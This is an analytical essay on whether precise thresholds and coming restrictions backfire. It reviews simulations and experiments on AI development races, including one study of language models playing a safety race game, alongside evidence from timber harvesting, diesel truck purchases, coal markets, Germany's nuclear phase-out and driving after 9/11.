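Lawmakers often prefer rules that a company can check by calculation, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations. Precise rules reduce honest mistakes, but they also let companies see exactly how much they can do without being penalized. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated 80 companies that learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit on risk. The companies choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly, and sometimes copy profitable competitors.

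In the simulation, 41.1% of companies ended up just inside the limit when the rule was precise, compared with 36.7% when it was vague. Economists call this clustering *bunching*. Under the precise rule, average harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale, and open violations became more common. Adjusting the limit in response to harm reduced average harm only slightly, to 0.194.

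A third design kept the rule precise but made the exact point of enforcement unpredictable, and let the regulator step in when it saw signs of harm, whether or not a company had crossed the line. Harm fell to 0.177 with no increase in the average number of audits, mostly because the regulator could intervene on signs of harm. That was only about as low as harm under the vague rule.

The simulation shows that precision can make a rule worse. It has no case without a rule, so it does not show that a precise rule is worse than none. Xufeng He chose the parameters rather than estimating them from real companies. He also assumed that companies copy each other more readily when rules are precise, and that the strategies closest to the limit do more harm, so some of the result follows from the assumptions.

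Those assumptions only partly fit AI compute thresholds. A developer can stop training just below the limit, as the simulated companies do, but its model will then usually be less capable, so avoiding the law may also reduce the danger. The threshold would increase risk only if the models just below it, which are exempt from the legal duties, were more dangerous than the larger models developers would otherwise have built. That could happen if developers got the same capabilities from less compute and did less safety testing because the law no longer required it.

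## Experiments on racing

The race models predict when rivals will give up safety for speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, is the most direct test of whether people behave that way.

### A race for a few pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end. The company further ahead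 at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

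The table shows the average earnings of players who always make the same choice and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

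At 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two fixed strategies does best by matching the rival, and both do best if both choose Safe. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions (recorded them before collecting data), but the results did not support these predictions. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble participants picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

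The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that participants weren't behaving as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, but the difference is barely significant at the 5% level when the groups are compared directly, and it is not significant in the regressions. A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference. The groups were recruited one after another over 13 months, and 69% of the 10% group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference may therefore have causes other than the risk.

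The maximum risk is the closest thing to a warning about accidents in this game. Raising it did not make participants significantly more reckless in any comparison, and it made them at most a little more careful.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because researchers who try enough patterns will find some by luck. The main analysis is a logistic regression covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. It estimates how each factor changes the *odds* of an Unsafe choice, meaning the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

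Participants tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest version of the regression, if a participant had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the opponent had chosen Safe (coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.192). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Simpler versions give coefficients of up to 0.863. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient is 0.282 and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

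The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the simplest regression that includes race position, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Being ahead is associated with fewer Unsafe choices only in regressions where the effect of a lead can depend on both players' choices in the previous round, and then mainly after both chose Safe. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.238 (p = 0.113) in one version and −0.296 (p = 0.048) in another that also includes the participant's first move. The second estimate means that each step of lead cuts the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. After a participant had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the same estimates add up to about +0.2, so leaders were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

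Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in the lead are more likely to be people who were already inclined to take risks. This could hide a real tendency to take more risk when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions show associations, not the effect of one round's choice on the next.

### What the game leaves out

In this experiment, as in the main model of Han and colleagues, a setback harms only the company that took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also harm its rivals and everyone else. People might take more care if their mistakes could hurt others, or less if they thought a reckless rival would probably cause the disaster anyway.

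The losing player also faces no risk of a setback. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns about 17 points on average. A player who chooses Unsafe from the start ties and averages 7. A real developer that falls behind is not protected from a catastrophe in the leader's laboratory.

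Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant one rival and the same prize, so their experiment cannot show that people with a rival take more risks than people without one. Their advice that policy should reduce competitive pressure goes beyond what they tested. The participants were people recruited through a website that supplies research volunteers, not governments or companies. Their average age was 28, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5.

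### Leaders and followers in patent races

Economists have also run laboratory races in which players spend money to reach a patent first but make no choice about safety. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's theory of multi-stage races. Tied competitors invested more near the end, but the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as the theory predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind.

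In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment that matched players randomly and anonymously, players made the most effort when tied, leaders made less, and followers made the least. This seems to contradict the idea that falling behind makes people race harder, but followers have different incentives in the two games. In a patent race, extra effort reduces a follower's earnings, and the follower gets nothing back if it loses. In the AI game, an Unsafe choice earns more immediately, and a player who ends up losing never faces the setback.

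A lagging AI company decides both how much to invest and how careful to be. Buying more computing power is like investing in a patent race, while skipping a safety test is closer to choosing Unsafe. Such a company could plausibly both spend less and test less, and an experiment that measures only effort would make it look as though it had stopped racing.

### Messages about a race with China

Public support may affect how hard a government can race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment within a survey of Americans; GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a sample of 2,000. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. GovAI then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles:

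- a security official argued that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Respondents then said whether the US should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The message about staying ahead had no clear effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and Hawking's had little effect.

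A warning about danger, if it had any effect, reduced support for racing. But the evidence is weak. Three messages and two questions give six comparisons, and even if no message worked, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level. Only one of two similar warnings had an effect, which is also odd unless people were responding to Musk himself.

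The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether talk of a race reduces support for safety rules. The comparison group also read that a race was beginning, so GovAI could compare different messages about a race but could not compare a race message with no race message. The question about cooperation mentioned common safety standards only as one possible form of cooperation. Respondents who wanted to keep up with China were about as likely as others to want cooperation (the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05).

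Polls have since asked about this trade-off more directly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought American leadership extremely or very important. Neither result shows how a message about China affects people's views. An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, randomly assigned about half of 42 volunteers to imagine being president during an AI crisis with China, then asked everyone how likely various kinds of cooperation were. Imagining the crisis may have raised these estimates, but the sample was small, and the volunteers were predicting cooperation, not saying whether they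 wanted it.

### Wargames in which informed players still race

Wargames come closer to real decisions by putting people in the roles of governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two of them states and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides the outcome. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

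The companies raced each other in almost every game in which research was public. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams usually formed national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In the facilitators' experience, neglect of safety by one country's companies could itself lead the other country to attack for fear of an accident. Teams that negotiated under time pressure at the end often broke their agreement within minutes. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation, and they were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

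Many of these players knew about the risks of AI and raced anyway, which suggests that awareness of accident risk is not enough to stop a race. But the game gave each team its own conditions for victory, and people trying to win a game may behave differently from people who might die. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies usually pulled ahead.

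The evidence also comes mostly from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. There was no comparison group, such as teams who played with the same technology but no rival, so the games can suggest how a race might go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

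### Language models as players

Researchers can run far more races with language models than with people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven models play the two-company race and compared 420 model records with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

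Some AI models responded to danger much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%, while people chose it 56% to 64% of the time at every risk level. Claude Opus 5's overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it had already switched to Safe at 60%. A theoretical model in which players copy the highest-earning strategies also predicts a sharp drop, but at a higher risk, with Unsafe chosen 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

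Pham and colleagues also told models what kind of executive they were playing. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore largely decide whether a simulated company races, so these results do not show that AI advisers would make a race safer.

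A model may also fail to follow the game. In a separate test, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. When Pham and colleagues framed the same game as different stories, it chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story. They did not run this full test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may follow the game better.

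## How firms in other industries acted before a rule took effect

Whether a deadline backfires depends on how much work people bring forward when they expect a restriction. Economists have measured this for timber, trucks and coal.

### How economists detect early action

Economists have to estimate what a company would have done without a rule, because nobody can observe it. They may compare people the rule would affect with similar people it would not. They may also look for a spike in activity before the rule takes effect and a slump afterward. For example, if dealers normally sell 100 trucks a month, but sell 130 a month for the six months before a rule and 70 a month for the six months after, buyers have made 180 purchases early. If sales instead go straight back to 100, those 180 trucks are sales that would not otherwise have happened.

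If firms respond to a coming rule only by doing planned work sooner, the rule can backfire only if the rushed work is more dangerous than it would have been without the rule, whereas any extra work they do adds danger of its own.

### Timber and the woodpecker

The US Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of protected species living on their land. Owners of suitable land where the species does not yet live can still cut down the trees. Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners did so to keep the red-cockaded woodpecker away in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and feeds in pines more than 30 years old. One colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber that could no longer be sold.

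Lueck and Michael used two government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, one from the mid-1980s and one from about five years later. Owners had harvested 385 of the plots in between. Lueck and Michael measured the threat by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, since the birds travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. For a 50-year-old stand of trees, the estimated chance of harvest was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171, the average in the part of the state with the most woodpeckers. Owners there also harvested their trees at an age about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think this three-year average reflects a few owners who made large changes, such as Ben Cone, who cut his harvesting age from 80 years to 40.

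The effect of colonies within five miles was smaller and not statistically significant, although the threat of restrictions should be greatest there. The law may already have stopped some of those owners from cutting. Woodpeckers are also concentrated in the Sandhills, so other differences between that region and the rest of the state could explain part of the result. But Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

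Harvesting at 50 years instead of 80 only changes when a timber company cuts its trees, but the woodpecker loses the years in which those trees are most useful to it. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills destroyed habitat that could have supported 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. The region had 84 colonies on private land in the early 1980s. On the high estimate, the Endangered Species Act reduced private habitat there if owners would have cleared fewer than 67 of those 84 sites without it. On the low estimate, it did so if they would have cleared fewer than 21. Nobody knows how many they would have cleared, and Lueck and Michael say that they cannot determine the Act's net effect. They also did not count owners who shot the birds or let the habitat decay.

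The government relaxed its enforcement in the 1990s. Under its Safe Harbor programme, for example, owners who protected the woodpeckers they already had faced no further limits if more arrived. Lueck and Michael's draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), found little sign of early cutting between 1993 and 1997. That suggests a gentler rule leads to less evasion, but the new data covered only owners outside the timber industry. Michael's earlier conference paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), had found that only industrial owners cut early, so the follow-up may have left out the owners most likely to do so.

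A proposed rule can be enough to start a rush. In 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. If that is accurate, it's the most extreme case in this section, and without the proposal, landowners might not have drained much of that land for years.

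### Trucks and the 2007 diesel standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on soot and other pollutants from new heavy trucks, starting with model year 2007, and cut the soot limit by 90%. EPA expected the new equipment to add about $3,200 to the price of a truck, while industry analysts expected $7,000 to $10,000. Trucks built to the old standard stayed legal, so buyers had a reason to order early.

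Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that buyers bought 31,164 trucks early, before an environmental rule took effect, and that sales then slumped by a similar amount. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, they predicted monthly US sales from 1991 to 2015 using economic output, oil prices, the calendar year and the season, then compared actual sales with the predictions. In their main version, sales were about 4,450 a month above the prediction for the seven months before the rule and 5,200 a month below it for the next seven. Average sales were about 14,400 a month.

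The estimate depends heavily on how many months they count. The totals below multiply their monthly estimates by the number of months.

| Months counted on each side of the date | Extra sales before | Lost sales after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,800 | 27,100 |
| 5 | 11,200 | 47,500 |
| 6 | 44,300 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 31,400 | 36,500 |
| 8 | 32,700 | 39,400 |

Oil prices rose by 66% in 2007, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins admit that they cannot fully separate the effect of oil prices from that of the rule. Their start date for the rule, July 2007, is also a problem, because manufacturers had to meet the standard for engines built from January. Their model also gives each year its own baseline, so it would miss extra sales spread across 2005 or 2006. This may be why NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a far higher figure of 104,077 early purchases, from a survey by the consultancy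 NERA that starts in 2005.

Both sides of the political argument over truck rules have produced evidence that supports their position. A study by the consultancy ERM (2022), paid for by three environmental groups, compared trucks with cars and found little sign of early buying around four truck standards, including the 2007 one. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected cars as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect car and truck buyers differently. Kenny Vieth, an industry analyst, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the sales figures plainly showed spikes. Early buying probably happened before the 2007 standard, but its size is uncertain by a factor of at least three.

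Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similar spike around the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards. They suggest that 2007 was different because the equipment was more expensive and less familiar, so buyers also worried about breakdowns. Their finding for 2002 conflicts with Lam and Bausell (2007), who found that North American truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before that deadline.

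The trucks bought early were no dirtier than they would have been without the rule, so the rush could not have made the rule backfire. It reduced the rule's benefit, because those trucks stayed on the road for years in place of cleaner ones. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins put the damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. Early buying also has a small benefit, because it lowers the price of freight, which pushes some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks out of service.

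EPA expected the standards to prevent 8,300 deaths a year. If each prevented death is valued at $5 million, an assumption made here for scale, $118 million equals the value of preventing 24 deaths in total. The dealers' figure for early purchases would raise that only to about 80. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's assumptions with what had happened by 2022 and concluded that EPA had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. EPA had predicted an annual cut of 2.6 million tons. Early buying is only one possible cause, since trucks may also have polluted more per mile or stayed in use longer than EPA assumed.

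### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Coal provides the most direct test of Sinn's green paradox. In 1990, Congress passed the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants starting in 1995. In theory, mine owners who expected lower sales after 1995 would sell more coal before then, and pollution would rise. Owners of high-sulphur coal would increase their sales the most because they had the most to lose.

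Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, examined the price, quantity and sulphur content of coal delivered to US power plants. They found strong evidence that prices fell after the announcement, as the theory predicts, and some indication that plants burned more coal, but no evidence that plants switched to coal with more sulphur. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

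Coal sellers seem to have reacted as the theory predicts, but buyers mostly did not. A power plant can burn only as much coal as it needs to meet demand for electricity, and many plants already faced state or local pollution limits. In *Going Full Circle* (2013), Di Maria and colleagues argue that research on the green paradox has largely ignored the buyers' side of the market.

### Staying below a threshold

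Companies can also avoid a rule by staying small. In the 1990s and 2000s, many French labour rules began at 50 employees, and France had far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. The number of firms normally falls smoothly with size, so a sudden drop at 50 is strong evidence that the rules influenced firms' behaviour. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins looked for the same kind of bunching around a date instead of an employee count.

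Bunching just below a threshold shows that firms avoided a rule, but not that anyone was worse off. A firm with 49 employees may have stayed below the threshold by turning away work, hiring contractors or miscounting its staff. To show that the rules backfired, a researcher would have to find that workers in such firms were less well protected than they would have been without the rules. If they were not, the threshold only limited how much good the rules did.

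### When a date brings compliance forward

A future restriction sometimes makes companies act more carefully before they have to. The Acid Rain Program was designed to encourage this. It gave power plants permits to emit sulphur dioxide, one for each ton, and let them save any they didn't use. Between 1995 and 1999 the limits covered only the dirtiest plants, and stricter limits followed in 2000. The plants cut their pollution well below the early limits and saved millions of permits. They later used many of these permits, so this too was partly a shift in timing, but the plants moved the clean-up earlier rather than the pollution. Cheaper rail transport also contributed to the cuts by making low-sulphur coal from the western states more attractive.

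In 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect, DuPont, then the largest maker of the CFC gases that destroy the ozone layer, promised to stop making them, although the treaty then required only a 50% cut. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, which made the promise cheaper to keep.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend giving credit for early compliance, or phasing a standard in gradually so that no single date gives buyers a strong reason to buy ahead of it. They also expect buyers not to rush when the savings from a rule cover its cost. EPA projected that later fuel-efficiency standards would save truck operators $170 billion in running costs, which would leave them little reason to buy an older model early.

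### Which of these conditions apply to AI training

In the cases where firms commonly acted early, doing so cost them little. A haulage company that buys a truck a few months early loses little more than the interest on its money. Timber owners also lose little by cutting pines early, since the most profitable harvesting age is 30 to 35 years anyway. Launching a nearly finished AI model a month early would likewise cost a developer little, but bringing forward a large training run would cost more because developers have little spare computing power.

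Firms also gain more from rushing when existing products stay exempt for longer. A truck built to the old standard stayed exempt for as long as it ran, which could be 20 years. The EU's exemption for existing AI models lasts two years, and newer models may make an exempt one obsolete before then. AI laws give a year or more of notice, which leaves companies time to rush, but notice alone did not cause a large spike in truck purchases before the 2010 standard. Uncertainty about the cost of complying probably encouraged people to buy trucks before the 2007 standard, and it seems likely to affect AI developers too.

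Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found early truck purchases equal to about two months of normal sales, and the dealers' figure equals about seven months. These amounts are 2% and 6% of ten years of sales. If AI developers rushed 6% of their work ahead of a rule that halved the hazard of the rest, the rule would backfire only if the rushed work were almost nine times as dangerous as normal, according to the break-even formula for rushing.

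But there are far fewer of the most capable AI models than trucks, so a single decision can greatly change the share that is rushed. If developers rushed one model out of ten, it would need to be only 5.5 times as dangerous. Rushing may also make a model more dangerous, because its developer may skip safety tests, whereas ordering a truck in a hurry does not make it dirtier. No study of trucks, timber or coal can show how much danger skipped tests would add.

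## When a restricted activity was replaced by a more dangerous one

A restriction can also push people towards something more dangerous than what they gave up. When a government closes a nuclear power station, for example, people still want electricity, so another source has to supply it.

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener used the term *risk–risk tradeoff* for cases in which reducing one danger increases another. They classified these cases by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

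| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: travellers avoid plane crashes and die in car crashes | *Transfer*: a dangerous factory moves abroad |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: a country closes its reactors, and expensive electricity leaves its people cold | *Transformation*: a reactor closes, and people near a coal plant breathe more soot |

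Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to estimate the dangers of both the restricted activity and its replacement, and to look for options that reduce both. A regulator responsible for only one of the dangers has little reason to do so.

### Germany's reactors and the coal that replaced them

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what the country's power plants would have produced without the closures. They trained a machine-learning model on records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and plant output, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output from 2010 to 2017 with and without the closures.

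The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. One TWh supplies roughly 300,000 households for a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more, gas plants produced 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated the emissions from the extra fuel using each plant's reported data, then the resulting deaths using published estimates of the harm from large European coal plants. They found more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Valuing each death at $7.9 million, they put the cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, over 70% of it from the deaths. They valued the reductions in accident risk and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year.

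When they instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, the estimated cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. The version of the study published two years later (Jarvis, 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*) also lowered the total, to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. But in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), one of the researchers reports that the effect lasted through 2019, the end of the longer data series.

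### How little leakage is enough

The leakage formula, the old hazard divided by the new one, can be applied to nuclear power using the 2020 figures. Hard coal accounted for about 80% of the extra deaths, or 880 a year. Dividing these by 28.5 TWh gives about 31 deaths per TWh. Jarvis and colleagues valued nuclear accidents and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour, or $3 million per TWh. At $7.9 million a death, that equals about 0.4 deaths per TWh.

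The table shows the share of nuclear output that hard coal would have to replace for a shutdown to do more harm than good. It uses both estimates of the harm from coal and also a nuclear cost ten times as high, which Jarvis and colleagues consider extremely conservative.

| Source of the coal estimate | Deaths per TWh of hard coal | Break-even share, normal nuclear cost | Break-even share, ten times the cost |
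|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions | 31 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Pollution monitors | 13 | 2.9% | 29% |

The actual share was 54%. These calculations leave out climate change, and including it would lower the break-even shares further. Replacing the reactors with gas would have done less harm, because gas plants emit far less soot and sulphur dioxide.

### Higher prices in Japan and smaller babies in Tennessee

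A shutdown can also kill people by making electricity more expensive. Japan stopped its reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel, which raised prices. According to Jarvis and colleagues, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. The paper concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. The leakage formula misses these deaths because the victims used less energy instead of switching to a more dangerous source.

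An earlier American case shows the effect of coal on newborns. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected reactors more strictly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public power company, closed its two nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, for several years. A drought had already reduced hydroelectric supply. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost output about one for one.

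Some coal plants raised their output a lot and others hardly at all. Severnini compared births near each group of plants in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. Where the concentration of airborne particles rose above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, babies were about 134 grams lighter. He found no statistically significant effect at lower concentrations. The legal limit was then 75, so the pollution that seems to have harmed these babies was lawful. Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, which covers the published version of the study, uses the Paradise plant in Kentucky as its example.

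The regulators had good reason to worry about these reactors. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. But assuming TVA's coal plants were as harmful as Germany's, closing the reactors would have saved lives on balance only if they were about 80 times as dangerous as a normal reactor. The best option was probably to repair the reactors faster, or to generate more of the replacement power at coal plants far from towns.

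### Accidents, waste and what would have happened anyway

The strongest objection to these studies is that an average of $3 per megawatt-hour is little reassurance to someone who fears a rare accident that would make a region uninhabitable. Jarvis and colleagues therefore asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the phase-out. They assumed the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer, so the policy would cost $250 billion over 21 years. Since the highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, the chance of an accident on that scale in Germany would have to be one in three.

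By one estimate, the world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is 0.4% to 1%. Less favourable assumptions narrow the gap between that figure and the break-even chance, the chance of an accident at which the phase-out's benefits would equal its costs. If the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would fall to about 10%. If a German accident also cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the break-even chance would be about 1%, and the phase-out might be justified. But that accident would cost about twice what Germany produces in a year.

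Some researchers also defend the stronger fear of large disasters. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* argues that killing 100 people at once can reduce the population more over time than killing 10 people a year for 10 years, partly because the victims lose more years in which they could have had children. This is a reason to give sudden disasters somewhat more weight, but it seems very unlikely to outweigh coal's deaths per TWh, which are about 80 times the nuclear figure.

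The objection about disasters matters more for AI. The German phase-out probably raised the expected number of deaths but lowered the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. If only catastrophe risk counts, it did not backfire. A rule that made AI safer but delayed new medicines would involve the same tradeoff between ordinary deaths and the risk of a rare disaster.

Others object that closing reactors encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the decision. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out caused all of the additional 30 TWh, their estimate of the phase-out's cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. In the short run, a grid has to use the plants it already has. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, which simulates the American grid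 with its existing infrastructure, likewise finds that coal, gas and oil would replace nuclear power. Neither calculation covers the possibility that German demand for solar panels made them cheaper for the rest of the world.

The results also depend on what Germany would have done without the 2011 decision. An earlier government had already agreed to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had recently extended their lives. If a later government would have reversed that extension, fewer deaths are attributable to Fukushima. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, attributes 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out by March 2026. That is about 63 million tonnes a year, compared with 36 million in the 2020 study. Part of the difference comes from the reactors that Germany closed after 2017,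 but WePlanet's figure is best read as an upper estimate.

### Driving after the September 11 attacks

Individuals can make the same mistake without a government order. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found 353 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of the previous five years. The crashes had killed 266 people aboard the four planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) later found that traffic on interstate highways stayed higher for a year.

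In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for time trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated 344 additional deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's first figure, and about 2,170 in total. Another version of their work gives 327 a month and up to 2,300 in total. Both teams found that the switch to driving caused hundreds of deaths, but the estimates depend heavily on how many road deaths would have happened anyway.

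Airport security may have had a similar effect. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay citing an estimate that the delays and costs of new procedures lead people to drive short distances instead of flying, causing 500 or more additional road deaths a year. The 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so at 500 deaths a year the procedures would save lives on balance if they prevented an attack of that size more than once every six years, but nobody knows whether they do.

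Frightened travellers do not always choose a more dangerous alternative. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports that Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but that neither car travel nor fatal accidents increased. After the London bombings of 2005, people took the Underground less and cycled more. Over the next six months, 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured, an increase of 15.4%, but Ayton and colleagues found no detectable rise in car accidents.

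### Restrictions that led to something safer

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known case of a restricted product being replaced by a safer one. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers of refrigerators and aerosols gave up CFCs. Some replacements, HCFCs, damage the ozone layer much less, and others, HFCs, do not damage it at all.

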